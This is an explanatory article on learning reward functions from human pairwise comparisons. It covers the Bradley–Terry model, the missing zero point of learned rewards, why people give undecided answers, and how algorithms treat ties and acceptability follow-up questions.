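# When a person cannot choose between two behaviours: indecision in preference queries and the acceptability follow-up question

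## How a reward is learned from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a machine on tasks whose goal nobody can write down exactly. A person looks at two examples of the machine's behaviour and says which is better. An algorithm uses many such answers to fit a function that scores behaviour, and the machine then trains to get high scores. Researchers have applied the method to simulated robots and video games, and companies use it to fine-tune language models.

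The method assumes that people can say which of two examples is better, but often they can't. The examples may look equally good, or each may be better in its own way, so the person replies "about the same" or "I don't know". One proposal is to then ask whether both examples are acceptable or both are unacceptable. How much this second question helps depends on what the first one leaves out.

### Clips, queries and rewards

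A person watches two short clips of a robot carrying a full cup of coffee across a room. In clip A, the robot slowly goes the long way round a table and spills nothing. In clip B, it cuts straight across and arrives sooner, but spills a few drops on the floor.

Each clip shows a *trajectory*, a recorded sequence of states (where the robot and the cup are) and actions (the commands to the motors). With a language model, a response to a prompt takes the place of the trajectory. The question "which of these two is better?" is a *pairwise query*. A *reward function* gives each step a number, and the sum of these numbers over a trajectory τ is its *return*, R(τ). The aim is to find a reward function that gives higher returns to the behaviour people prefer.

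The answer "A" is a *comparative label*, because it ranks one behaviour against another. An *absolute label*, such as "acceptable" or "seven out of ten", describes one behaviour by itself. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the trade-off between them. Someone who grades a single clip has no fixed reference point and has to keep her own standard steady from one clip to the next. Someone who compares two clips can judge each against the other, but each answer carries little information.

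Two groups independently proposed learning from such comparisons in 2011, according to the same survey. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built the version with deep neural networks that later work mostly follows. One network chooses actions and another predicts rewards. While the agent practises, the algorithm picks pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour and sends them to a person to compare. The reward network adjusts to fit the person's answers, and the agent trains on the rewards it predicts. With 900 answers, collected in under an hour, the group trained a simulated hopping robot to do backflips.

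They chose comparisons over scores mainly because people gave them more consistently. They also tested the choice without people, by training one reward network on simulated comparisons and another on the true total reward of each clip. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because the rewards there varied so much in size. On Atari games, neither method did consistently better.

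### The Bradley–Terry model

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the algorithm needs a rule that turns returns into probabilities. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If R(A) = 2 and R(B) = 1, the difference is 1 and σ(1) ≈ 0.73, so the model predicts that people choose A 73% of the time. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea to predict the odds of a win from the gap between two players' ratings. The probabilities for A and B add up to one, so the model gives no probability to a person naming neither as the winner, and algorithms need an added convention to handle such answers.

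To get from answers back to rewards, the algorithm looks for the reward function that makes the recorded answers most probable. In practice it minimises the negative log-likelihood, summed over all answered queries:

loss = − Σ log σ(R(winner) − R(loser))

In the cup example, an answer of "A" adds −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31 to the loss and an answer of "B" adds −log 0.27 ≈ 1.31. The more surprising answer also has a larger effect on the rewards. After "A", the algorithm raises R(A) and lowers R(B) in proportion to 0.27, and after "B" it does the reverse in proportion to 0.73. These changes cancel out when 73% of the answers are "A", so the gap in return settles at the log-odds of the answers, log(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. That would lower the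 predicted chance of "A" in the cup example from 73% to 71%.

If log-odds come from a single reward function, they must add along a chain of comparisons. Suppose 73% of people prefer A to B, and 73% prefer B to a third clip, C. Each preference has log-odds of about 1, so the log-odds of A over C must be about 2, and the model predicts that 88% will choose A. If only 60% do, no reward function reproduces all three figures. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states the general condition that an exact reward exists only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. Practitioners fit the model even when this condition fails, in which case the learned reward is a compromise between inconsistent comparisons.

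Summing reward over the clip assumes that people judge a clip by its total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people look more at regret, meaning how far a clip departs from the best decisions available. In one of their examples, one car is speeding towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it, and another escapes the wall with a scrape. The first car has the higher summed reward, since nothing bad has happened to it yet. On 1,812 human preferences about a delivery game, regret predicted the answers better than summed reward did (a test loss of 0.573 against 0.620, where guessing gives 0.693). However, a follow-up by Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, finds that wrongly assuming summed reward does no great harm as long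 as one avoids a specific pitfall.

### The missing zero point

Only the difference R(A) − R(B) enters the formula. Add the same constant c to the return of every trajectory, and

(R(A) + c) − (R(B) + c) = R(A) − R(B)

so every choice probability stays where it was, and so does the loss. Returns of 2 and 1 predict 73%. So do 102 and 101, or −8 and −9. More data won't settle the matter, because no possible set of comparative answers favours one of these pairs over another. The size of the gaps is a different story: doubling the returns to 4 and 2 changes the prediction to 88%, so answers do pin that down.

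Comparisons show which of two behaviours is better, but not whether either is good enough. For example, the cup experiment could be run in two versions. In the first, both clips end with the coffee safely delivered, and A is a bit smoother. In the second, both end with a broken cup on the carpet, but in A the coffee misses the laptop. If 73% of people choose A in each version, the two experiments produce the same data and the same reward gap of 1. Comparing all four clips in one pool would place the deliveries above the breakages, but no point on the resulting scale would mark where acceptable behaviour begins.

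Statisticians fix the free constant by convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), for instance, makes the scores of all items sum to zero, and Christiano and colleagues shifted their predicted rewards to a mean of zero. Zero then stands for the average of the items in the pool, so a robot that has only dropped cups would get positive scores for its better drops.

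With language models, each prompt has its own free constant, because people compare responses to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that adding any function of the prompt to the reward changes neither the choice probabilities nor the best policy under the constrained objective it studies. The ambiguity is therefore harmless for that kind of training, but it becomes a problem when somebody reads the score as a grade, since a response that scores 5 on one prompt may be worse than a response that scores 3 on another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, advises against treating raw scores as absolute utility and recommends checks such as accuracy on comparisons held back from training.

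### When the missing constant matters

Adding the same constant to every trajectory's total reward makes no difference to a system that only ranks trajectories and picks the top one, but adding a constant to the reward at each step can reverse what the system learns to do.

Suppose the robot loses 1 point per second and 5 points for a spill, and the episode ends when the cup arrives. A clean delivery has a return of −10 if it takes ten seconds and −20 if it takes twenty, so the robot learns to hurry. If we add 2 points to every second, those returns become +10 and +20, and the robot does best by never arriving. Comparisons of two-second clips can't reveal this change because the gap between a clean clip and one with a spill is still 5 points. The clean clip goes from −2 to +2, and the clip with a spill goes from −7 to −3.

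The reversal can happen only if episodes can end at different times, because the constant adds the same amount to every episode when they all last equally long. Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes from their experiments because ending an episode when the robot falls over reveals information about the task. They replaced the early stop with a penalty and let the episode continue.

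Answers to preference queries do constrain a constant added to each step's reward when the clips differ in length. If A lasts five steps and B three, a constant c on each step adds 5c to A's return and 3c to B's, leaving a difference of 2c in the formula. In their 2022 experiments, Knox and colleagues made such pairs from clips that reached the end of an episode. They moved the clip's window one or two steps later, so that the episode ended sooner within it, and filled the remaining time with steps of zero reward.

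When the group removed these pairs from the human data and assumed summed reward, the learned behaviour scored −12.7 on a scale where 1 is optimal and 0 is moving at random. With the pairs included, summed reward gave near-optimal behaviour in every run when the data was split into five or ten parts. The regret model scored 0.999 even without the pairs, which suggests that people's answers contained the information and that assuming summed reward lost it. The group points out that the repair assumes people place no value on the time after an episode ends. But a robot that has delivered its cup, for example, can then do something else useful.

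Comparisons between trajectories of different lengths reveal how much each step adds to or subtracts from the return. However, a constant added once to every trajectory's return still cancels out, so these comparisons can't determine where the line between acceptable and unacceptable lies. That line matters whenever the system could also decline to act. Suppose a robot plans sixteen routes through a cluttered room and carries out the one with the highest return. If all sixteen spill coffee, it picks the one that spills the least, when most people would rather it stopped and asked for help.

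Developers of language models use the same procedure, which they call best-of-N sampling. The model writes N responses, and the system returns the one that the reward model scores highest. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, tested it with a small model that continued film reviews. A sentiment classifier stood in for the human labeller. Because it could reject both candidates, the learned reward had a zero point. As N went from 1 to 32, the average quality of the chosen continuation improved, but the number of unacceptable continuations that the reward model scored as acceptable rose from 104 to 210.

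Rho and Lee attribute the rise to hard prompts, on which the model almost never writes anything acceptable. On these prompts, each extra candidate is mostly another chance for a bad response to get a high score by luck. The direction of the result fits that argument, but the counts should be read with some caution. They report a precision of 88% at N = 32, meaning that 88% of the accepted continuations were acceptable. At that precision, 210 errors would require 1,750 accepted continuations, but they report testing on 1,000 prompts.

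## Why people cannot choose between two behaviours

A person who watches two clips of a robot carrying coffee and replies "I can't say" has given an *undecided answer*, meaning any reply that names no winner. At least six different situations can lead to that reply:

- The clips look alike. Both show the robot going round the table, and the only difference is that its arm is a few degrees higher in one of them.
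- The clips differ but are equally good. The robot passes the table on the left in one and on the right in the other. Both deliveries take ten seconds and spill nothing.
- Each clip wins on a different criterion. One delivery is slow and clean, and the other is fast and spills a few drops.
- The person needs to know something that the clips don't show. In both, the robot puts the cup down just out of view, perhaps on the table and perhaps on somebody's notes.
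- The person doesn't want to be responsible for the choice. The coffee lands on Anna's notes in one clip and on Ben's in the other.
- The person is tired. This is the three-hundredth pair of the afternoon, and she has stopped looking closely.

Giving both clips the same reward is right for the deliveries to the left and right of the table. It could be badly wrong for the pair in which the cup ends up out of view, since the notes may be soaked in one clip and dry in the other.

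### Clips that look alike

Some undecided answers result from the way an algorithm picks its questions. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) trained simulated robots using several reward networks that had learned from the same answers. The algorithm showed people the pairs of clips for which the networks disagreed most about which was better, because answers about those pairs should improve the networks most. But the two clips often looked identical to people because the positions of the robot's joints differed only slightly. Hejna and Sadigh therefore added a skip button and chose more of the pairs at random.

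Skipping is safer than guessing if guesses are often wrong. In a comparison of four users, performance started to decline when fewer than about 75% of a user's answers agreed with the task's true reward.

The question budgets were small because the reward networks had already trained on related tasks. Each agent's budget was 36 questions for moving a point to a goal, 48 for reaching a target with an arm, 64 for closing a window and 100 for closing a door. Hejna and Sadigh write that users didn't need to skip that often, but show the skip rates only as bars on a chart, without percentages. The main results come from a single expert who knew both the method and the tasks. Three more people repeated the arm-reaching task, but all were familiar with robot learning, so members of the public might skip far more often.

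On the window and door tasks, the expert skipped fewer questions with the pre-trained networks than with PEBBLE, an earlier algorithm that starts from scratch. Late in the window task, the pre-trained version showed the expert a closed window and an open one, while PEBBLE showed two arm positions that were hard to tell apart. So the same person can look decisive or indecisive depending on how varied the robot's behaviour is.

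The expert trained four agents at once on each task, so the door task would have required up to 400 answers in about an hour. Hejna and Sadigh didn't measure fatigue. A study could look for it by repeating some early pairs near the end and checking whether the person now skips them.

### Equally good or incomparable

When two clips clearly differ, an undecided answer may express *indifference*, meaning the person judges them equally good. It may also express *incomparability*, meaning the person judges that neither is better and that they aren't equal either. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, defines incomparability the same way and adds that the definition excludes mere ignorance. If a person has a ranking but hasn't worked it out yet, the clips are still comparable.

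The most commonly suspected cause is a conflict between criteria. *Regulating Emotions during Difficult Multiattribute Decision Making* gives the example of a student with two job offers, one with a private office and an 18-minute commute, and the other with higher pay and more holiday. Neither offer *dominates* the other, meaning that neither is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one.

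Philosophers often call such options "incommensurable", but they also use the word for several other things. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, describes its uses as a jumble of loosely related ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* includes James Griffin's case of "trumping", where any amount of one value outweighs any amount of another. A person for whom cleanliness trumps speed picks the clean delivery however long it takes, so she is not undecided.

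The philosophers Ronald de Sousa, Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang have used a test, the small-improvement argument, to show that two options are not exactly equal. In clip A, the robot takes 20 seconds and spills nothing. In clip B, it takes 10 seconds and spills a few drops. The test then goes as follows:

1. The person can't choose between A and B.
2. A slightly better version of A, called A+, takes 19 seconds and also spills nothing. She prefers A+ to A.
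3. She compares A+ with B. If A and B were exactly equal, anything better than A would also be better than B, so she should choose A+.
4. If she still can't choose, A and B were not exactly equal.

This doesn't prove that A and B are incomparable, because people can miss small differences. *Eliciting the just-noticeable difference*, a working paper in economics, cites evidence from psychophysics that people can't tell options apart unless the options differ significantly. Indifference is then not transitive. A may seem the same as B, and B the same as A+, while A+ seems better than A. R. Duncan Luce formalised this pattern in 1956 as the *semiorder*, in which each option has a value on a single scale and a person prefers one option to another only if its value is higher by more than a fixed threshold.

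Suppose the threshold is 1 and the values are A = 0, B = 0.6 and A+ = 1.2. The person notices that A+ is better than A, but she doesn't notice the difference of 0.6 between B and either of them. Her answers pass the small-improvement test even though one number describes each option completely. For example, the three clips could show clean deliveries along the same route, lasting 20, 19.4 and 18.8 seconds, and the person might be unable to detect differences of less than a second.

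A larger improvement can distinguish between the two explanations. If the person compares A and B on a single scale with a threshold of 1 and can't choose between them, A is at most 1 below B. Raising A by more than 2 then puts it more than 1 above B, so she must choose it.

If two behaviours are incomparable, a person may still be unable to choose between them after one is noticeably improved. In the earlier example of the slow, clean clip (A) and the fast one with the spill, suppose the person is sure only that avoiding the spill is worth between 3 and 30 extra seconds. Clip A takes 10 seconds longer, which falls inside that range, so she can't choose. Shortening A from 20 to 15 seconds is an improvement five times as large as the one-second difference she can just detect, but A still takes 5 seconds longer, which is also inside the range. She is sure to prefer A only when it takes less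 than 13 seconds.

This larger test assumes that the threshold is the same for every pair, but someone who notices a one-second difference between otherwise identical routes may need a much bigger difference when the routes also vary in other ways. The test also can't show why the range from 3 to 30 seconds exists. *The small improvement argument (2008)* objects that the original test confuses incomparability with vagueness in words such as "better than". If "better" has no sharp boundary, there may be no fact about whether a clean delivery in 15 seconds is better than a spill in 10. An algorithm that has only the person's answers can't distinguish vagueness from incomparability, but it can still learn from the test that a single reward with a small margin for error doesn't fit this person.

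### When people would rather flip a coin

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked participants recruited online to decide which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants read each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of dependent children. One group could also answer "flip a coin", while the other had to choose a patient.

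In the first study, 62 people with the coin option and 60 without it answered the same 15 questions. (An appendix gives the numbers as 60 and 59, but the vote counts fit the larger figures.) If people choose the coin because they see the patients as equal, half of those people should pick each patient when the coin is not available. Counting each coin answer as half a vote for each patient should therefore reproduce the results of the group without the coin option.

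Summed over all questions, counting each coin answer as half a vote for each patient gives the more popular patient 77% of the vote, but the group without a coin gave that patient 83%. Leaving out the coin answers gives 89%, which is too high. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the people who chose the coin would have picked the more popular patient if forced to choose.

The gap was widest on the tenth question, where 35 of 62 people chose the coin, 22 chose the more popular patient and 5 chose the other. Splitting the coin answers evenly would give the more popular patient 64%. In the group that had to choose, 54 of 60 people (90%) picked that patient. McElfresh and colleagues also describe pairs of patients who differed only in whether they had three or four drinks a week. Most people wanted to flip a coin, but when they had to choose, they overwhelmingly gave the kidney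 to the one who drank less.

Many participants evidently saw a difference and knew which way they leaned, but wouldn't choose who got the kidney on that basis. They may have thought one drink too trivial a reason, or they may have wanted to avoid responsibility. Psychologists studying moral choices have found that people often "do not want to play god". The vote counts don't show which motive people had. The group's significance tests pool each person's 15 answers as if they were independent, which exaggerates the certainty of the overall result. The tenth question doesn't have this problem, since each person answered it only once.

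The second study examined when people decline to choose. Each participant answered 40 questions about randomly generated patients. After the group removed people who failed attention checks, 132 participants remained with the coin option and 132 without it. Of those with the option, 26 never used it, which left 106 people for the models of indecision. The group fitted each model to 20 of a person's answers and tested it on the other 20. In the table, *utility* is the value a person places on an option, like the return of a clip, and λ is a threshold that the model estimates for each person.

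| When the person declines to choose | People it fitted best, out of 106 |
|---|---|
| The two utilities are closer together than λ | 29 |
| Both utilities are above λ | 22 |
| The two utilities are further apart than λ | 11 |
| Both utilities are below λ | 8 |
| Neither option is better on every criterion by at least λ | 0 |

A neural network was the best fit for another 30 people, a standard choice model for 5, and random answering for 1. No explanation was clearly best, and even the better ones predicted answers only moderately well. For the median participant, the small-difference model gave the actual answers a typical probability of about 43%, compared with 33% for guessing among the three replies.

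Each model assigns a score to "A", "B" and "decline", and the probability of a reply is proportional to e raised to its score. In the small-difference model, the scores are u(A) − u(B), u(B) − u(A) and λ. With λ = 1 and two equally good clips, the chance of declining is

e¹ / (e⁰ + e⁰ + e¹) ≈ 58%

This figure is the same whether both clips have a utility of 2 or −2. In the model where people decline because both options are bad, choosing A, choosing B and declining have scores u(A), u(B) and λ. With λ = 0, the chance of declining is 6% when both utilities are 2 and 79% when both are −2. If this model describes a person, her undecided answers provide information about how good the clips are that comparisons between clips can't provide.

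The ranking of the models is less certain than it appears from the counts. In the group that had to choose, the models based on differences beat the standard choice model (a median log-likelihood of −0.47 against −0.55, where higher is better). McElfresh and colleagues infer that models of indecision describe even forced choices more accurately, but the gap may instead come from the fitting procedure. The scores u(A) − u(B) and u(B) − u(A) are twice as far apart as u(A) and u(B). Because the researchers restricted every weight in the utility function to between −1 and 1, the difference-based models could predict more decisive answers. The models based on both options being good or both being bad, which use u(A) and u(B) directly, did no better than the standard one. The same advantage may have helped the small-difference model in the coin group.

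The zero for the criteria-based model shouldn't count heavily against incomparability either. That model scores each patient only by the criterion on which he or she does worst relative to the other. A patient who is one year older than the other gets the same score whether or not he or she also has two more children, but people can feel torn between criteria and still care how large the advantages are.

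### Two good options or two bad ones

In the kidney experiment, flipping the coin still gave one of the patients the kidney, so participants couldn't use it to reject both. In *A vignette study of option refusal and decision deferral*, Berens and Funke (2020) let participants reject both options. The 312 participants, mostly students, each read eight short descriptions of one everyday decision, such as a choice between two seminars or two flats. For each description, they could choose either option, decide later or take neither. The descriptions varied in how attractive both options were, whether a piece of information was missing and how soon the decision was due.

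People refused both options 36% of the time when both were unattractive and 1% of the time when both were attractive. They postponed the decision 24% of the time when they had weeks to spare and 2% of the time when the deadline was close. Refusal thus depended on how attractive the options were, and postponement on how much time people had. Half of the versions offered two unattractive options, and these accounted for 97% of refusals but only 51% of postponements. A researcher could therefore be fairly confident that refused options were bad but could infer almost nothing about the quality of postponed ones, and a single "I can't decide" button would not distinguish the two responses.

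Missing information had a weaker effect than one might expect. When both options were attractive and there was plenty of time, people postponed 28% of decisions if a piece of information was missing and 19% if nothing was. When the options were unattractive, missing information seemed to make people less likely to refuse. Berens and Funke attribute this to their design, because the information that completed the description of two bad options was itself unfavourable, such as exam rules that made both seminars even less appealing.

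The study also offers some evidence about responsibility. People who habitually leave decisions to others, a trait called buck-passing, were not significantly more likely to refuse or postpone. Refusing seems to have been a sensible response to two unattractive options, since people rated their satisfaction with it at 74 out of 100, compared with 59 for choosing one and 54 for postponing. However, these were everyday decisions about people's own lives, and people may feel differently about choosing between Anna's notes and Ben's.

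People can also find it hard to choose between two good options, even if they rarely refuse them. In *Mutual inclusivity improves decision-making by smoothing out choice’s competitive edge*, Leng, Frömer and colleagues (2024) measured how torn people felt when choosing among options that ranged from bad to good. In their first experiment, 82 participants rated consumer products and then picked their favourite from sets of four. They could pick only one product on half the trials, and as many more as they liked on the other half. Afterwards they rated on a five-point scale how conflicted they had felt about each set.

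When people could pick only one product, they felt more conflict over sets of very good or very bad products than over sets in between, after controlling for how much the best product stood out. Letting people pick more than one lowered average conflict from 2.61 to 2.15, mostly for the good sets. People who had to start with one of four bad products felt little relief at being allowed to take another.

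A second experiment reversed the task: the 98 participants began with all four products and removed the one they wanted least. Allowing them to remove more than one again lowered conflict, though only from 2.25 to 2.17, and this time conflict fell most for the bad sets. The pattern suggests that people feel torn between good options because they have to give some up, and between bad options because they have to keep some. Both patterns reappeared in experiments without a time limit.

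People also made their first choice faster when they were allowed to choose more than one option (2.57 seconds, down from 2.87), with little loss of accuracy. In a separate experiment, a three-second limit made people faster but barely changed their conflict ratings (2.58 with the limit, 2.56 without). Hurrying people through preference queries may therefore produce more answers without making the questions easier.

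The experiments give only indirect evidence that replying "both are acceptable" or "both are unacceptable" would bring the same relief. Participants chose products for themselves, so picking one meant losing the others, whereas someone judging a robot's behaviour loses nothing by preferring clip A to clip B. Leng and colleagues also measured feelings of conflict, and someone can feel torn and still give an answer.

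In their data, participants tended to keep the products they valued above the average of everything they had rated, and to reject those below it. The more conflicted they felt about a set, the more below-average products they kept. If people judge robot clips in the same way, "acceptable" may partly mean "better than most of what I have seen today" rather than being an absolute label, and a difficult comparison just beforehand may make them more lenient.

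### What an acceptability question could reveal

Two clips that a person can't rank may still both be good or both be bad. *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* allows for such cases in its discussion of value. It also describes a harder case, in which an option combines a good feature with a bad one and is not good, bad or neutral overall. A very fast delivery with a large spill might be an example. A person who can't compare it with a slow, clean delivery may also be unable to say whether it is acceptable.

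Asking an undecided person whether both clips are acceptable or both unacceptable (an *acceptability follow-up*) is therefore more useful in some cases than in others. None of the experiments above included this question after an undecided answer, so the entries in the table are based on reasoning about each cause.

| Cause of the undecided answer | Can the follow-up help? |
|---|---|
| The clips look alike | Yes. One label fits both clips, and the person doesn't need to find the difference between them. |
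| The clips are equally good | Yes. The label separates two clean deliveries from two broken cups. |
| Each clip wins on a different criterion | Partly. Both clips may be acceptable, but the label doesn't reveal how many seconds a spill is worth. If one clip is acceptable and the other isn't, neither reply fits. |
| The clips don't show something important | Rarely. She may need the same missing fact to judge acceptability, unless something visible, such as a broken cup, already settles it. |
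| The person doesn't want responsibility | Sometimes. She may refuse to rank Anna's notes against Ben's and still call both spills unacceptable. If she objects to judging at all, a second question won't help. |
| The person is tired | No. The follow-up makes the session longer, and she may answer it just as carelessly. |

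## What learning algorithms usually do with an undecided answer

Suppose a hundred people compare clips A and B of the coffee robot. Fifty choose A, twelve choose B, and thirty-eight can't say. The Bradley–Terry model has only two outcomes, so the algorithm needs a rule for the thirty-eight. It can drop them, make people choose anyway, count each as half a vote for either clip, or treat "can't say" as a third outcome with its own probability. The rule has a large effect on the learned gap R(A) − R(B):

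| Treatment | What the algorithm fits | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the undecided answers | 50 for A, 12 for B | 1.43 |
| Force a choice, and the 38 guess | 69 for A, 31 for B | 0.80 |
| Label them half and half | 69 for A, 31 for B | 0.80 |
| Model the tie | 50 for A, 12 for B, 38 ties | 1.00 |

In the first three rows, the gap is the log-odds of the votes. In the last row, the gap comes from a formula explained below and is correct only if people behave as that formula assumes.

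### Discarding the pair

People who hesitate between A and B tend to see little difference between them, so dropping their answers exaggerates the gap. This bias would not arise if undecided answers were a random sample of all answers. In the kidney study, leaving out the coin answers likewise exaggerated the more popular patient's lead.

A discarded answer may also contain information about how good the clips are. The clearest case comes from a simulation. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark for algorithms that learn from comparisons. Because human answers are slow and expensive to collect, a program that knows the true reward plays the part of the teacher. It applies these rules in order:

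1. If the higher of the two returns is below a "skip" threshold, discard the query.
2. Otherwise, if the returns differ by less than an "equal" threshold, label the pair half and half.
3. Otherwise, name a winner, with some randomness or a few mistakes if the experimenter wants them.

With a skip threshold of 10 and an equal threshold of 2, returns of 20 and 21 get a half-and-half label. Returns of 3 and 9 lead to a skip, even though the second clip is much better. Returns of 3 and 3 also lead to a skip, because the program never gets to the equal threshold.

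Lee and colleagues reason that a teacher would want to discard a pair when neither clip shows the desired behaviour, and they call such pairs "incomparable". The simulated teacher scores every clip on a single scale and can rank a return of 9 above a return of 3, so these pairs aren't incomparable in the sense used earlier. A skip means that both returns are below 10, which amounts to two absolute labels of "poor". The algorithm discards both labels and the ranking.

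A review, *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), also describes skipped queries as incomparable, and *RIME* (2024), a method for learning from unreliable answers, uses the same low-return rule for its skipping teacher. In *To Go Far, Go Together*, Kim and Choi (2026) simulate users who want a robot to move at different speeds. Their program discards a pair when both clips score less than a tenth of that user's average, so it discards only pairs in which the user would dislike both clips. Kim and Choi apply skipping together with four other disturbances, so their results don't show how much skipping alone harms learning.

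Skipping did no apparent harm in the benchmark. When Lee and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, it walked better with a teacher that skipped poor pairs, or one that gave half-and-half labels to close pairs, than with a perfect teacher that always named the better clip. They describe the skipped queries as pairs of similar behaviours, but their algorithm skips pairs because of low returns, not similarity. Perhaps a robot learns little about walking from being told which of two falls was better. The benchmark didn't include an algorithm that used skips as evidence that both clips were poor, so it can't show whether that would have worked even better.

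A simulated skip has a clear meaning only because the programmer defined it, and an algorithm can't safely interpret every skip from a real person the same way. Hejna and Sadigh added their skip button for clips that looked alike, and two excellent clips can look alike.

### Forcing a choice

Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, calls a query "strict" if the person has to pick one of the trajectories. Comparisons collected for language models are usually strict too. Under a strict query, someone with no preference must still pick an option, and the algorithm can't distinguish that answer from a confident one.

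*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) works out what happens if people who see a tie pick at random. In the opening example, the thirty-eight split evenly, nineteen to each clip, and a true gap of 1 becomes a learned gap of 0.80. The clips stay in the same order, but the learned gap is always smaller than the true one.

The reward gaps also shrink unevenly, so rescaling the rewards can't fully restore them. Suppose A is 1 above B, and B is 1 above a third clip, C. Random guessing reduces each of these gaps to 0.80, which puts A 1.60 above C. But comparing A with C directly gives a gap of 1.67, when the true gap is 2. No single reward function now fits all three sets of answers exactly, even though the people who gave them had consistent values.

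How much this matters depends on whether people really guess. In the kidney study, most people who wanted to flip a coin apparently leaned towards the more popular patient. Suppose the thirty-eight undecided people lean slightly, twenty-three towards A and fifteen towards B. If they vote that way, the forced vote is 73 to 27, and the learned gap is the correct 1.00. Forcing a choice then recovers information that people would have withheld. It makes most sense when people see a difference but are reluctant to act on it, and least when the clips look identical.

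In Lee and colleagues' benchmark, the algorithms performed well with perfect teachers, skips and half-and-half labels, but often performed poorly when the teacher flipped 10% of its answers or chose winners with Bradley–Terry randomness. Softening every label slightly, a common remedy for errors in training data, didn't help. These results are a reason to avoid wrong answers, but they probably overstate the harm from forcing people to choose when they are undecided. A flipped answer can reverse an obvious winner, while a guess between two nearly equal clips misstates only a small difference.

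Liu and colleagues also tried to undo the shrinkage in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, an existing collection of more than 160,000 comparisons between chatbot responses in which labellers had to name a winner. With a small language model, their correction raised accuracy on test comparisons from 53.3% to 60.4%. When they applied it to a larger model, two other language models acting as judges chose the corrected version in 55.8% and 53.7% of the cases where they named a winner.

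These gains are weak evidence that the correction restores the true gaps, because accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, and shrinkage doesn't change that. As described, the procedure seems to shrink the network's gap further, since it converts that gap into a larger "corrected" gap and fits the corrected one to the answers. In the opening example, the corrected gap would settle at 0.80 and the network's own gap at about 0.64, which is further from 1 than before. The improvement may come from another effect of changing the loss.

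### Labelling the pair half and half

A half-and-half label gives each clip a target probability of 0.5. If d stands for the gap R(A) − R(B), the loss for that pair is

loss = −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d)

For a half-and-half label, the slope of the loss is σ(d) − ½, where d is the difference between the two clips' returns. The slope is negative when d is below zero and positive when d is above zero, so the loss is lowest when the returns are equal, at log 2 ≈ 0.69. It rises to 0.81 for a gap of 1 and 1.13 for a gap of 2, whichever clip is ahead. Each half-and-half label therefore pulls the two returns together, more strongly the further apart they are.

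This is the average of the losses for "A" and "B", so over many answers it leads to the same rewards as random guessing, without the random variation from individual guesses. It also has the same bias, so both treatments give a gap of 0.80 in the opening table. In the kidney study, counting coin answers as half votes also understated the more popular patient's lead.

For two clips that are almost equally good, a half-and-half label is still better than a hard one. If the algorithm has a single answer of "A", the loss −log σ(d) keeps falling as the reward gap d grows, so the answer sets no limit on the gap. A perfect teacher's answer pushes the rewards apart just as hard when the clips are nearly equal as when they differ greatly. This may be why half-and-half labels beat perfect answers in the walking task.

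The same task suggests that an algorithm needn't avoid questions likely to end in a tie. Lee and colleagues gave it 2,000 queries and compared ways of choosing them. Picking the pairs about which the reward network was most uncertain produced more half-and-half labels than picking at random, but also better walking. They expect uncertain pairs to be informative even when the answer is a tie. But a person might mistake ignorance or a conflict between criteria for equality, whereas their teacher reads the exact returns and never does.

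When each clip is better on a different criterion, a half-and-half label implies an exact trade-off that the person may not hold. Suppose a person is sure only that avoiding a spill is worth between 3 and 30 extra seconds. She can't choose between a fast delivery with a spill and a clean one that takes 10 seconds longer, so the label pushes the algorithm to value a spill at exactly 10 seconds. She also can't choose when the clean delivery takes 20 seconds longer, and that label pushes the value towards 20. If the reward subtracts a fixed amount per second and per spill, the two labels together give a value of 15 seconds.

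If the clean deliveries had taken 4 and 6 seconds longer, she would have given the same replies, but the algorithm would have settled on 5. The figure depends on which questions she happened to be asked. The range of possible values would summarize her beliefs better, but a single reward function cannot represent a range.

### Giving ties their own probability

Rao and Kupper extended the Bradley–Terry model in 1967 so that a tie is a possible outcome:

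P(A wins) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + k·e^R(B)), with k > 1

P(B wins) has the same form with A and B exchanged, and the tie gets the remaining probability. A larger k makes ties more likely, and k = 1 gives the ordinary model. The algorithm can estimate both k and the rewards from the answers.

In robotics, the same idea appears as a query with an "About Equal" button. Bıyık calls this a weak comparison, in contrast to a strict one. Suppose a person sees the gap between two returns with some random error and names a winner only if the gap she sees is larger than a *minimum perceivable difference*, δ. If the error follows a logistic distribution, then

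P(A wins) = σ(R(A) − R(B) − δ) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^δ·e^R(B))

This is the Rao–Kupper formula with k = e^δ. It can also be seen as a noisy version of Luce's semiorder. With δ = 1, so that k = e ≈ 2.72, the probabilities are:

| R(A) − R(B) | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 46% | 27% |
| 1 | 50% | 38% | 12% |
| 2 | 73% | 22% | 5% |
| 4 | 95% | 4% | 1% |

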